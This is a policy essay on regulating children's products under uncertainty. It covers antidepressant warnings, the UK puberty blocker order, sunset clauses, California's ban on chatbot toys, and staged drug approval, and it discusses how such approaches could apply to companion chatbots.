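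The trials were good evidence of a short-term increase in suicidal thoughts and behavior, but they provided little evidence about suicide itself. If about 2,200 patients took a drug and none died by suicide, the true risk over those few weeks could still have been anywhere from zero to 1 in 700. The trials lasted only four to 16 weeks, which was too short to measure what happens to depressed adolescents who go untreated for years.

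The warning was a mild measure, since doctors could still prescribe antidepressants. The FDA wanted them to watch young patients more closely at the start of treatment. In a later pooled analysis, Bridge and colleagues (2007) estimated that among depressed young people, one extra patient improved for every 10 treated, and one extra had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide for every 112. Those figures favor careful treatment over no treatment, although an improvement and a suicide attempt are not equally important.

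Many doctors and families seem to have responded by avoiding the drugs. Lu and colleagues (2014) compared what happened in 11 American health plans after the warnings with the earlier trend. By the second year, antidepressant use was 31% below the expected level among adolescents and 24% below it among young adults. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which they used as a stand-in for suicide attempts, were 22% above the expected level among adolescents and 34% above it among young adults. Suicides did not change detectably.

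Soumerai and colleagues (2024) reviewed 34 studies of the warnings and relied on the 11 with the strongest designs. These studies found fewer visits for depression, fewer diagnoses and less treatment, and some found more drug poisonings and suicides. They showed little sign of the closer monitoring the FDA wanted. The reviewers called on the agency to reconsider the boxed warning.

Critics accept that prescribing fell but dispute the rise in attempts. Barber, Miller and Azrael, who study suicide and injury at Harvard, objected that psychiatric drug poisoning is a poor measure of attempts because it includes accidents and misses overdoses of common painkillers, which young people often use. Other sources did not show the same rise. In the national survey of high school students, the share reporting a suicide attempt in the past year fell from 8.5% in 2003 to 6.9% in 2007.

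There is therefore strong evidence that the warning reduced treatment, but much weaker evidence that it increased suicidal behavior. Better analysis can only partly fix this weakness, because the warning reached every American doctor at once and left no unwarned group. Lu and colleagues used adults aged 30 to 64 for comparison, but antidepressant use fell in that group too, by about 15%.

The FDA gave the warning a clear reason and a narrow aim, and had full power to revise it. It did so in 2007, when trials in adults led it to extend the warning to ages 18 to 24 and to add that depression itself raises the risk of suicide. But it had not set up a study of how the warning affected treatment, or decided how much lost treatment would lead it to reconsider. The boxed warning was still in place when Soumerai and colleagues published their review, twenty years after the FDA first ordered it in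 2004.

### The British order on puberty blockers

Britain's restriction on puberty blockers includes more of the five parts. These drugs suppress the hormones that drive puberty. Doctors use them for children who enter puberty very early, and have also given them to adolescents distressed because their gender identity differs from their sex. In April 2024 an independent review led by the pediatrician Hilary Cass found that the evidence for this second use was weak. The National Health Service (NHS) in England had already stopped routinely prescribing the drugs for that purpose.

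In May 2024 the UK health secretary used emergency powers to stop new private prescriptions of puberty blockers for under-18s with gender-related distress, and prescriptions from doctors elsewhere in Europe. The order lasted three months from June 3. The High Court upheld it in July after a challenge by the campaign group TransActual. The next government renewed the order several times and extended it to Northern Ireland. In December 2024 ministers made it indefinite, with a review in 2027, after the Commission on Human Medicines, which advises them on drug safety, found that continued prescribing posed an unacceptable risk. Patients already taking the drugs could continue.

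Neither allowing puberty to proceed nor suppressing it is a neutral default. Puberty makes permanent changes to the body, including a deeper voice or breast growth, and an adolescent who wants to avoid them has limited time to do so. Suppressing puberty may also have lasting effects, because bones gain much of their density in those years and researchers know little about what the drugs do to the developing brain.

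Supporters of the order stress these unknowns and the thin evidence of benefit. They also doubt that the drugs simply give a child time to think. In an English study of 44 patients who took them, 43 went on to hormones that masculinize or feminize the body. The study can't show whether the drugs set children on a path they would otherwise have left or clinicians chose patients who were very unlikely to change their minds.

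Opponents say that the order overrides the judgment of doctors and families, denies care to a small and distressed group, and applies a stricter standard of evidence than is usual in pediatrics, where many treatments lack trials. They also object that the same drugs remain legal for treating early puberty. That comparison is only partly fair, because stopping puberty carries different risks at seven than at 13.

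Some campaigners also claimed that earlier restrictions had caused a surge in suicides. Louis Appleby, the government's adviser on suicide prevention, examined deaths among patients of the national youth gender clinic and found five suicides in the three years before a court ruling curtailed access in December 2020 and seven in the three years after. He concluded that the data did not support the claim, but the numbers were too small to rule out a modest effect.

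The government linked the restriction to Pathways, a trial that King's College London was to run with about 226 participants. Half would start the drugs at once and half after a year, and researchers would follow all of them for two years. This design is fairer to participants than a placebo, which they would soon recognise anyway. But the two groups differ in treatment for only the first 12 months, so the trial could detect early changes in well-being or bone density but not effects in adult life.

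People on both sides of the dispute opposed the trial. Some argued that no child should take the drugs until researchers had traced the roughly 9,000 former patients of the youth clinic. Others said families cannot freely consent to a trial when it is the only way to get a treatment. In February 2026, before the trial had enrolled anyone, the government paused it because the medicines regulator had raised concerns about long-term harm and suggested a minimum age of 14. Most children are well into puberty by 14, so a trial with that age limit would provide little evidence about early treatment, when the drugs can prevent the most change.

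The order gives its reason and has a narrow scope. Ministers can revise it, and their review is due in 2027, but they will have to decide without the trial's results. Even if the first participant had enrolled in January 2026, her two years of follow-up would have ended in January 2028. Someone who was 13 when the emergency order began will turn 16 in 2027.

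## Setting an end date with a sunset clause

Britain first restricted puberty blockers through temporary orders, which worked like rules with a sunset clause. Each would have expired if ministers had done nothing. The current order has only a review clause, so it will stay in force unless ministers revoke it.

### Who has to win the next vote

Passing a law is much harder than blocking one, because a bill usually has to get through committees and two chambers and then be signed by a governor or president, while its opponents need to stop it only once. With a sunset clause, the rule's supporters have to pass a bill to keep it, whereas with a review clause its opponents have to pass one to change or end it. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, observes that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in what happens if the legislature does nothing, but that the effort of legislating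 makes this difference large. Australia's minimum age for social media has a review clause, so it will stay in force after the review unless Parliament votes to change it.

The break-even model helps compare the two defaults. Take the earlier product with 1 unit of benefit and a 20% chance of 10 units of harm, and suppose the government has banned it. A study then settles whether it is harmful, but the legislature may fail to act on the answer. If the ban lapses under a sunset clause and the product is harmful, a million children a year lose 9 units each. If the ban stays under a review clause and the product is safe, they lose 1 unit each. If the legislature is equally likely to fail to act in either case, the review clause is better, because 0.2 × 9 is more than 0.8 × 1. The two clauses are equally good at a 10% probability of harm, which is also the break-even probability for the ban itself.

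A sunset may still be the better choice for a ban that was justified when lawmakers passed it. Lifting a child safety law is politically risky, so legislators are probably more likely to leave a useless ban in place under a review clause than to let a needed one lapse under a sunset. If they would let a needed ban lapse one time in ten but leave a useless one in place half the time, the expected loss is 0.18 million units a year with the sunset and 0.4 million with the review clause. In this example, the sunset is better whenever a useless ban is more than 2.25 times as likely to survive as a needed one is to lapse.

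Lawmakers can also make a law's expiry depend on a finding. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, call this a conditional sunset and give the example of one that depends on an evaluation of the law's effects.

### California's ban on chatbot toys

California's SB 867, which Governor Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, bans making, selling and trading toys that contain companion chatbots. The ban ends on January 1, 2031. The law defines a toy as a physical product for play by children under 16, though drafts reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) had set the age at 18.

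Legislators had some evidence of immediate danger. *SB 867* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes tests of four chatbot toys by the US Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organization. One toy, a teddy bear called Kumma that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, told the testers where to find knives, pills and matches, and talked to them about sexual kinks. The Senate passed SB 867 unanimously and the Assembly passed it by 74 votes to 1, according to *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, from the office of the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla.

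Like most California laws, the ban takes effect on the January 1 after signature, so it lasts four years. In even-numbered years, the legislature cannot pass bills after August 31, except urgent bills, which need a two-thirds majority. SB 867 reached a Senate committee in early April, an Assembly committee in June and its final vote on August 31. A renewal bill on the same schedule would need evidence by about the end of 2029.

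| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | The ban takes effect |
| End of 2027 | Researchers finish recruiting families for a study |
| Mid-2029 | They stop following the children, after at least 18 months each |
| End of 2029 | They publish their findings |
| Early 2030 | A legislator introduces a renewal bill |
| August 31, 2030 | Last day to pass it |
| September 30, 2030 | Last day for the governor to sign it |
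| January 1, 2031 | The ban ends |

The four-year ban therefore leaves time for about 18 months of follow-up, and only if researchers start recruiting at once. If the exposure window for such toys runs from age three to five, two yearly cohorts will spend all of it under the ban and four more will spend part of it.

Nobody is required to run that study. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), does not require research, safety standards or a report to the legislature, and it names no body to review the ban. SB 243's yearly reports, which start in July 2027, will contain little about the banned toys because nobody may sell them.

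### Evidence while the toys are off sale

Some evidence doesn't depend on sales in California. Testers can buy toys elsewhere and check what the toys tell a child about matches. Researchers abroad can watch children play with them, as a team did for the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, which covers children up to age five. According to the health news site The Doctor Will See You Now, that team found only seven relevant earlier studies worldwide, none of which looked directly at how toddlers interact with the toys.

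California could also serve as the comparison group for states that still allow the toys, but comparing whole states would reveal little. If 5% of young children in those states own such a toy, and it lowers their scores on some measure of social skill by 0.2 standard deviations, the average difference between states would be 0.01 standard deviations, and researchers would need roughly 310,000 children to detect it. They would do better to recruit children in other states who own the toys and match them with similar Californians, although parents who buy the toys may differ from other parents in ways that matching misses.

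A randomized trial in California would be difficult. The law has no exemption for research, and anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. Researchers could perhaps lend a toy to a family without selling or exchanging it, since the law does not forbid owning one. But the law also bans manufacture, so a California company apparently can't build a safer prototype even to test it.

### Does the ban only postpone the question?

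The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, made this objection to legislators in March in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026). It argues that lawmakers will be no closer to a regulatory framework when the ban expires and may face an industry short of investment. Because the ban treats a toy with strong safeguards like a toy with none, it also removes manufacturers' incentive to compete on safety. The foundation would have used the four years to write standards with manufacturers. It was commenting on a broader draft, and its worry about tutoring tools is weaker now that the law covers only physical products for younger children.

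The bill's sponsor, the advocacy group Children Now, told the Assembly committee that the pause gives policymakers and experts time to develop safety standards, transparency requirements and consumer protections. In its fact sheet *SB 867*, the group adds that companies should not experiment on children to find out whether a product is safe.

Four years is plenty of time to write standards for the dangers that testers found, because an adult can check whether a toy bear gives advice on knives. But nobody can know whether talking toys weaken children's friendships until some children have used them. The text of the law supports the Reason Foundation's argument over the sponsors', because the sponsors' case depends on work that the law doesn't assign to anyone. The foundation's claim that lawmakers will be "no closer" goes too far, though, since companies can still sell the toys in other states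 and researchers can study them there.

Padilla has also described a different purpose, which was to stop AI toys "until they are proven safe for kids" (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *New Study of AI Toys Highlights Need for Padilla's Proposed Moratorium*). A fixed date cannot do that, because the ban will end in 2031 whether or not the toys have been proven safe. A conditional sunset could have come closer to that goal.

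### Pediatric drug law from 1997 to 2012

American drug law shows what an end date can achieve when paired with a report. In 1997 Congress offered companies six extra months without generic competition if they studied a drug in children at the FDA's request. It set the offer to expire on January 1, 2002, and required a report a year before that.

The FDA's report, *The Pediatric Exclusivity Provision* (2001), advised Congress to renew the program with changes. In less than three years the agency had asked for 332 studies, companies had completed more than 58, and 25 drugs had earned the extra protection. But the program gave companies no incentive to study drugs that had no patent or other protection left to extend. These included six of the ten drugs that doctors most often prescribed to children without adequate labeling, and companies had studied none of the six under the program. The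 FDA also found too few studies of newborns.

The consumer group Public Citizen opposed the renewal bill as a windfall. It cited FDA estimates that the program would cost consumers $14 billion over 20 years, while the studies cost companies between $1 million and $7.5 million. Congress renewed the program three days late, on January 4, 2002. Applied Clinical Trials (2002) reported that by then 56 drugs had received the protection and 31 had new pediatric labels, including nine with significant changes to dosing, safety information or use.

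The renewed law also addressed one of the gaps the FDA had reported by setting up a way to study drugs whose protection had run out. In 2003 Congress required that some drugs be studied in children, after a court ruled that the FDA could not impose such a requirement by itself.

| Expiry date | What was due to expire | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2002 | The incentive | Renewed it on January 4, 2002 |
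| October 1, 2007 | The incentive and the study duty | Renewed both on September 27, 2007 |
| October 1, 2012 | The incentive and the study duty | Made both permanent in July 2012 |

Congress had to revisit basic questions at each deadline. *FDA's Authority to Ensure That Drugs Prescribed to Children Are Safe and Effective* (Thaul, 2012) lists some it considered in 2007, such as why it should pay companies for studies the FDA could simply require, and how the higher drug prices compared with the cost of the research. Congress kept both programs, so the deadlines mainly forced legislators to keep answering the first question rather than settling it.

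When Congress removed the end dates in 2012, it ordered a report by July 2016 and another every five years after that, according to the FDA. In effect, Congress replaced a sunset clause with a review clause once the program had a record.

This is good evidence that a deadline combined with a report can improve a law, but weaker evidence that the deadline alone caused the improvement, because Congress amends many permanent laws too. The renewals were also easier to pass than most. In 2007 Congress put them in the same act as the fees that drug companies pay the FDA, and without that act the agency would have lost a significant part of its funding, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *FDA Amendments Act of 2007 (P.L. 110-85)*. Drug companies also had a financial reason to support the incentive, whereas toy companies have good reason to let SB 867 expire.

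The law also had two advantages that SB 867 lacks. Companies had to study a drug to earn the reward, so the law generated its own evidence. Researchers can often measure the right dose for a child within months, so a five-year term was long enough to learn from.

Repeated expiry can make it hard for companies to plan, as a related program shows. Since 2012, a company that wins approval for a drug for a rare childhood disease has been able to earn a voucher for faster FDA review of another drug. The company can sell the voucher, often for $100 million or more. Congress extended the program several times, sometimes only for months, and let it lapse in December 2024. Drugs that already had the right FDA designation could still earn a voucher, but companies starting new projects could no longer count on one. Congress revived the program in early 2026. Developing a drug usually takes far longer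 than any of these extensions lasted, so a company deciding whether to start has to guess whether several future Congresses will renew the program.

### What research on temporary laws has found

Gersen found mixed evidence for the common suspicion that legislators renew expiring laws without thinking. Congress made a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers permanent despite extensive evidence that it had little or no influence on employers, but it let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992. He concluded that neither automatic renewal nor automatic expiry was the norm, though he relied on individual cases, not a systematic count.

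Kysar (2011) is less hopeful, arguing that sunsets do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The legal scholars Antonios Kouroutakis and Sofia Ranchordás have written about emergency laws that legislatures keep extending. For example, Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974 and kept renewing it or passing new versions until it passed a permanent law in 2000.

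Expiry dates also give lobbyists a scheduled chance to lobby again. Gersen thinks this could discourage companies from misleading legislators, because the companies must come back to them every few years. But legislators also get repeated chances to extract support from companies that want a law extended, and considering extensions takes up their time. Gersen cites an estimate that expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of 56% of congressional committee chairs in 1992.

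Gersen's most useful warning for rules on children's products is that a company may do as little as it can get away with if a rule requires costly changes and may soon end. Legislators would then see a weaker effect than a permanent rule would have had, and might drop a rule worth keeping. He therefore expects legislators to learn more from temporary laws when the evidence comes from outside sources, such as scientific research, than when it comes from how companies respond to the law. A temporary ban on promises of lasting friendship would be vulnerable to this problem, because a company might switch off the promises for two years without redesigning anything else.

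Politicians often add a sunset to win over opponents, though SB 867 had the majorities to pass without one. Underhill and Ayres tested whether sunsets raise support with 1,639 American adults, who each read about a law on drug overdoses or on the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. The law had no sunset, a fixed one or a conditional one, and a liberal, conservative or neutral slant. Sunsets did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. The study surveyed members of the public in 2019, so legislators may respond differently.

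### Choosing the date

1. Work backward from expiry. Add up the time needed to recruit children, follow them, analyze the results and pass a bill. A study that recruits for a year, follows each child for two years and takes six months to analyze needs about three and a half years, and the legislature may need most of another. SB 867 would have had to last at least five years to make use of it.
2. Pick an outcome that researchers can measure in time and that could change the decision. For chatbot toys, this might be whether children who use one for a year play less with other children. If lawmakers waited to learn about depression at 25, the date would be so distant that companies would treat the rule as permanent. Harms of that kind call for a review clause with regular reports.
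3. Put the study and its deadline in the same law. The 1997 drug law required a report a year before expiry and said who had to write it. Without that, the date only forces a vote.
4. Decide what applies if nobody acts. When SB 867 ends, California's general chatbot rules will presumably still cover the software inside the toys, which makes an accidental lapse less dangerous. If a lapse would leave children with no protection from a serious harm, lawmakers should use a review clause or arrange a short automatic extension while they vote.
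5. Avoid strings of brief renewals. If the evidence is late, one extension matched to the study's new finishing date is easier for families and companies to plan around than several short ones.
6. Count the children. Each extra year of a ban or a permission adds another cohort, so a longer term has to buy a better study, not just put off an awkward vote.

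## Approving a product in stages with adaptive licensing

Under adaptive licensing, a regulator reconsiders a product several times and allows only some people to use it in the meantime, whereas a sunset clause makes lawmakers reconsider a rule once, on a date they picked years earlier.

Adaptive licensing was developed for medicines, which regulators ordinarily license through a single yes-or-no decision. Doctors can treat a drug as safe and effective from the day it is approved, even though the evidence is the same as the day before. *Adaptive licensing* (2012), whose lead author was Hans-Georg Eichler of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), set out an alternative. The company first commits to a plan of further studies. The regulator then approves the drug for a small group, usually people who are seriously ill and have no good treatment. Doctors and researchers track the people who take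 it, and at agreed points the regulator widens, narrows or withdraws the approval.

### One drug through the stages

A hypothetical drug is meant to treat a form of childhood arthritis that destroys joints. In one country, 20,000 children have the disease, and existing treatments have failed 2,000 of them. The drug causes serious liver injury in one child in 400, but nobody knows this yet.

| Year | Who takes the drug | What researchers learn | What the regulator does |
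|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 children in a trial | Swelling falls within six months | Approves it for the 2,000 children whom other treatments have failed |
| 1 | Those 2,000, all on a register | Five have liver injuries, four of them under six | Withdraws it for under-sixes and requires blood tests for the rest |
| 3 | Older children with severe disease, plus a trial in moderate disease | Scans show less joint damage in both groups | Adds 6,000 children with moderate disease |
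| 6 | Both groups | Children with severe disease move better, but those with moderate disease do no better than on an older drug | Withdraws it for moderate disease |

There was about a two-in-three chance that no child in the first trial would have a liver injury. If the regulator had then approved the drug for all 20,000 children, about 50 would have had one. Eichler, Baird and colleagues (2015) distinguish a drug's inherent risk, here one in 400, from its realized risk, the number of people it harms, in *From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways*. Staging can keep the realized risk small while doctors find out who is vulnerable, though it can't change the inherent risk.

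They also argue that slow diseases are as urgent as fast ones. Children with this arthritis can benefit only until their joints are beyond repair, and each year without the drug, another annual cohort reaches that point, whether the period in which treatment can help lasts two years or ten. The argument assumes that the drug works. If the drug is harmful, each year of early access exposes another cohort to it.

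The case for monitoring relies on drugs with unusual side effects. Doctors needed about 10,000 cases worldwide to connect thalidomide with limb defects in babies. Investigations of a vaccine for the 2009 flu pandemic began after Swedish officials had received only six reports of narcolepsy. But Eichler and colleagues concede that monitoring is still poor at detecting a small increase in a common condition, such as heart attacks among people with diabetes. A small increase in depression among teenagers who use chatbots would be just as hard to detect, so a register alone would not be enough.

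In year six the regulator takes the drug away from 6,000 children whose families may be sure that it helps. Eichler and colleagues say that adaptive licensing needs the political will to do this, and that experience shows how hard it can be.

### The European pilot

The EMA tested the idea from March 2014 to 2016 on medicines that companies were already developing. According to the EMA's *Adaptive pathways*, companies submitted 62 applications and the agency chose 18 for detailed meetings. Six went on to joint advice from the EMA and the bodies that assess whether a medicine is worth paying for, and a seventh received ordinary scientific advice. The agency judged most proposals unsuitable and told those companies to develop their drugs in the usual way.

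The pilot tested only planning and was too short to show whether the EMA would withdraw a drug after a disappointing result. The agency relied on existing tools, such as conditional authorization, which Europe has had since 2006, rather than creating a new type of license.

Critics thought the scheme would lower standards. IQWiG, the German institute that assesses the benefits of treatments, objected in *Adaptive pathways* (2016) that drugs would reach patients sooner on less evidence, and that neither the companies nor the EMA knew how to get reliable answers from everyday medical records afterward. It quoted the EMA's own report, which described most companies' plans for this data as vague and found little critical discussion of bias. The institute also complained that the agency had kept details of the seven cases confidential.

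In its defense, the EMA correctly says that it still approves a drug only if the expected benefits outweigh the risks. But regulators are less certain of that balance when they decide earlier, and only good later evidence can make up for this. IQWiG's criticism is strong because the companies' plans were weakest on collecting that later evidence.

### Accelerated approval in the United States

The United States has much more experience with a simpler version. Since 1992 the FDA has granted accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumor, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then usually run a confirmatory study to test whether patients live longer or feel better. Accelerated approval has two stages, and the company can often sell the drug to the whole market for that use after the first.

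Three recent analyses counted outcomes after accelerated approval. Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* covers all diseases up to 2024. Ronnebaum's *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* goes up to 2025 but leaves out vaccines, blood products, and gene and cell therapies. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) covers only cancer drugs approved up to 2022.

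| Analysis | Benefit confirmed | Still waiting | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of Cancer Research | 55% | 32% | 13% |
| Ronnebaum | 60% | 26% | 14% |
| Tibau and colleagues | 61% | 20% | 19% |

Of the 234 approvals in the first row that have reached an outcome, 45, or about one in five, ended in withdrawal. Approving products early leads to some failures, but the gains have been large. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022, an average of about three and a half months per patient.

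A drug's approval can also be confirmed without evidence that the drug helps patients live longer or better. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that this was true of a third of the cancer drugs that were approved between 2013 and 2017 for delaying the disease's progression and later confirmed.

Many follow-up trials finish late. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that 54% of 177 such trials for drugs approved between 2012 and 2021 missed their due dates. The problem has eased but persists. Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, found 24 overdue requirements in January 2026. Half were less than five months late, but seven were more than a year late, including one nearly five years late. The drug with the most eligible patients, which treats a type of lung cancer, had more than 33,000.

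Once a drug is on sale, patients have little reason to join a trial that might give them something else, even if the drug did not go through accelerated approval. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) describes Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases that the FDA approved in 2021 on condition that the company run a further safety study. By the fall of 2025, the company had enrolled 21 of the planned 300 patients. Liver damage was one of the risks the study was meant to examine, and the FDA had meanwhile identified dozens of cases that the drug possibly or probably caused.

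A company's delay in finishing a trial may be evidence that its drug is less beneficial. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 cancer approvals that the FDA eventually confirmed, and found that the most beneficial drugs tended to finish their trials soonest. A company wants the result if its drug is good, but earns more by waiting if the drug is doubtful. This supports Orben and Matias's idea of lowering the evidence needed to act when a company delays research, although studies of rare diseases can be slow even when the company isn't stalling.

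### What Congress changed in 2022

Congress gave the FDA stronger powers in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, the agency can require a confirmatory study to be under way before it approves the drug. By the day of approval, the FDA must set the study's conditions, which may include enrollment targets and a completion date. It can use a faster procedure to withdraw approval if the company doesn't pursue the study diligently or if the study fails. The company still gets notice, a meeting, a written appeal, and an advisory committee if it asks for one. The public can also comment. Companies must report progress every 180 days instead of once a year.

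Starting the study early seems to shorten the time to withdrawal. Among the 31 cancer approvals that ended in withdrawal, Tibau and colleagues found a median time of 3.8 years when the study had begun by the time of approval and 7.3 years when it had not. The numbers are small and the ranges overlap, so the true gap could be narrower.

For a children's product, those extra years would expose several more cohorts. Suppose a regulator approves a product with a three-year exposure window and withdraws it after four years. Six cohorts will have used it for at least part of their window, including two for all of it. If withdrawal takes seven years, the figures rise to nine and five.

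Kaltenboeck and colleagues count 25 withdrawals of cancer approvals since 2021, compared with six between 1999 and 2021. Most companies agree to a withdrawal when the FDA asks, but three have fought. The process took 11 months for the breast cancer use of Avastin, 30 for Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, and seven for Pepaxto, the only one of the three withdrawn under the new powers. That is progress, but a withdrawal can still take years, because these figures exclude the time before the FDA makes its proposal. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that on September 30, 2026, the FDA withdrew its June 2020 approval of one use of a lung cancer drug after a trial failed to show longer survival.

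### Early access, late studies and contested withdrawals

Drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy show the pattern in children. The disease destroys muscle, and boys who have it usually lose the ability to walk by their early teens, so families can't wait long. In 2016 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Exondys 51, which is meant to restore a missing muscle protein. Trials had found less than 1% of the normal level of the protein, while key agency staff thought at least 10% was needed to make a benefit likely. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the manufacturer, Sarepta, missed its deadline for confirmatory data and still sells the drug. In November 2025 Sarepta published trials of two similar drugs, which did not significantly improve children's ability to climb stairs after 96 weeks. The company still plans to seek full approval.

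Sarepta's gene therapy Elevidys departed further from Eichler's plan. The FDA first approved it in 2023 for young children who could still walk. The confirmatory trial missed its main goal, with treated children gaining 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale and the placebo group gaining 1.9. The FDA still granted full approval for children who could walk, partly because some secondary measures had improved, and extended accelerated approval to those who could not. After several patients died of acute liver failure, the agency demanded that shipments stop. Families campaigned for access, and the FDA soon let treatment resume for patients who could walk.

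Those families had a serious argument, because their sons would lose the chance of treatment while researchers ran another trial. But if regulators widen an approval after a failed study, companies have little reason to run a good study.

In Europe, by contrast, a conditional authorization works like a sunset clause, ending after one year unless the authorities renew it. Even so, withdrawing a drug can be slow. Translarna, another Duchenne drug, had been on sale since 2014 when the EMA's expert committee advised against renewing its authorization in September 2023. The European Commission let the authorization end only in March 2025, after appeals and further reviews.

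In both systems, regulators grant access quickly, companies finish the promised studies late, and patients and companies resist withdrawal. The best remedy in Eichler's design is to withhold wider approval until the company finishes the study. American regulators give up most of that leverage when the first approval already covers every patient the company hopes to reach. Manski's limited-quantity license would preserve more of it by capping sales until the results arrive.

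### What staged approval of a children's chatbot would need

Five things that regulators take largely for granted with medicines are missing or incomplete for chatbots.

| Requirement | Medicines | Children's chatbots in 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| A gatekeeper who can refuse | The FDA or EMA | None for companion chatbots. California will require companies to assess risks before release from July 2027, but nobody has to approve the result |
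| A defined product | A fixed molecule and dose | Partial. California requires a new assessment after a substantial modification |
| Age checks | The doctor knows the patient's age | Partial. From January 2027, California requires operating systems to send apps an age bracket based on what the person setting up the account enters |
| Enrollment of early users | A trial or register | None |
| Limits on use outside the approved group | Partial, since American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other uses | None by stage. California's and New York's chatbot laws set the same rules for ages 9 and 17 |

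The FDA already decides whether some chatbots can be sold. A company generally needs the agency's authorization to sell a chatbot as a treatment for depression, because that makes it a medical device. The company can sell the same chatbot as a friend without this review because it makes no medical claim, even though a lonely 13-year-old may use it the same way in either case.

A chatbot is harder to define as a product than a drug is, because a company can change it overnight. The 2022 act lets a medical device company submit a plan of future software changes for approval and then make those changes without a new application. A regulator of companion chatbots could similarly approve limits on their behavior, such as a ban on promising lasting friendship, and require a new review only when an update crosses those limits. The tests would have to be good enough to catch such updates.

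Limits on use would depend mostly on age checks, and a child can enter a false birth date. The federal GUARD Act would require stricter age verification if it became law. Even good checks would not stop a child from switching to a general assistant that can act as a companion when asked. Access to a drug is easier to limit because a pharmacist controls who receives it.

It is also unclear which children should get access first. Medicines usually go first to the sickest patients, who have the most to gain and the fewest alternatives. Lonely children might gain the most from a companion, but they may also be the most likely to become dependent. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the adolescents who preferred the warmer chatbot had poorer relationships with family and peers. Starting with 17-year-olds would be safer, but the results might not apply to 13-year-olds, whose possible sensitivity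 is the reason for caution.

A regulator that started with ages 16 and 17 could recruit about 3,100 volunteers, give half of them the chatbot immediately and the other half a year later, and compare the two groups' dependence and loneliness. If the results were good, it could repeat the trial with 13- to 15-year-olds before general release. This process would take at least three years and could not show whether the chatbot affects depression at 25, so the regulator would have to keep following the first users after the chatbot went on sale. Like the FDA, it would be relying on an early sign and would need to be willing to reverse its decision.

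Staged approval also depends on the product being new. Most American teenagers have already used a chatbot, so the first stage would take access away from nearly all of them. AI toys suit the method better, because California has banned their sale until 2031 and few children would lose access. Legislators could amend the ban to license a few thousand toys for families who join a study.

### Proposals for approval before sale

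Some lawmakers and scholars want companies to prove that products are safe before selling them. An early draft of California's AB 1064 would have created a state board to sort AI products for children by risk and prohibit the most dangerous. Legislators removed the board before passing the bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed. The legal scholar Andrew Tutt made a broader proposal in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), for a federal agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until trials had shown them to be safe and effective. Among existing laws, the EU's AI Act comes closest. It will require some educational systems, such as those that grade students, to undergo a conformity assessment before sale. Companies will mostly carry out the assessment themselves, and companion chatbots are not on the list of systems that need one.

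Requiring approval before sale is attractive mainly because it gives companies a reason to get results quickly, since they can't sell to children without them. After an accelerated approval, a company can sell while the study drags on.

The strongest objection is that companies release new models every few months, so a one-year trial would often end after the tested model had been withdrawn. Meanwhile, children would use older models, which may be less safe than their successors. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell also list the difficulty of defining the product as a reason drug-style approval fits advanced AI poorly. Approving behavior instead of models would answer part of this objection, but a company would still need to show that each new model behaves as the old one did.

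The cost of trials would be hardest on small companies. At a hypothetical $1,000 per child, the 3,100-person trial would cost $3.1 million, which a large AI company could easily afford but which might put a small maker of reading apps out of business. Large companies might therefore welcome an approval requirement as a barrier to rivals. A government could reduce the problem by paying for one trial of a feature that many products share, such as long-term memory, and letting every company rely on the result.

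In the United States, there is a legal obstacle to licensing chatbots that doesn't apply to drugs. If courts decide that chatbot output is protected speech, requiring permission before publishing it could count as a prior restraint, which judges almost never allow. A rule limited to physical toys or to products that make health claims would be easier to defend than one covering every chatbot a child might use.

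## Making producers study children

Staged approval works only if somebody runs the studies, and for decades hardly anybody ran them in children. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused limb defects in thousands of babies, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked. *A New Ethical Challenge for Institutional Review Boards (IRBs)/Ethics Committees (ECs)* describes how manufacturers then added disclaimers to their labels saying the drugs had not been tested in children. Doctors prescribed them to children anyway, often because they had nothing better.

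Harry Shirkey, an American pediatrician, first called children "therapeutic orphans" in a 1963 talk, according to Pharmacy Times' *Have Children Truly Ever Been 'Therapeutic Orphans?'* (2023). Connolly's *Creating the "Therapeutic Orphan"* recounts that by 1972 Shirkey was asking whether Congress had meant to single out children for neglect in its drug laws of 1938 and 1962. Harm to children had helped prompt both laws.

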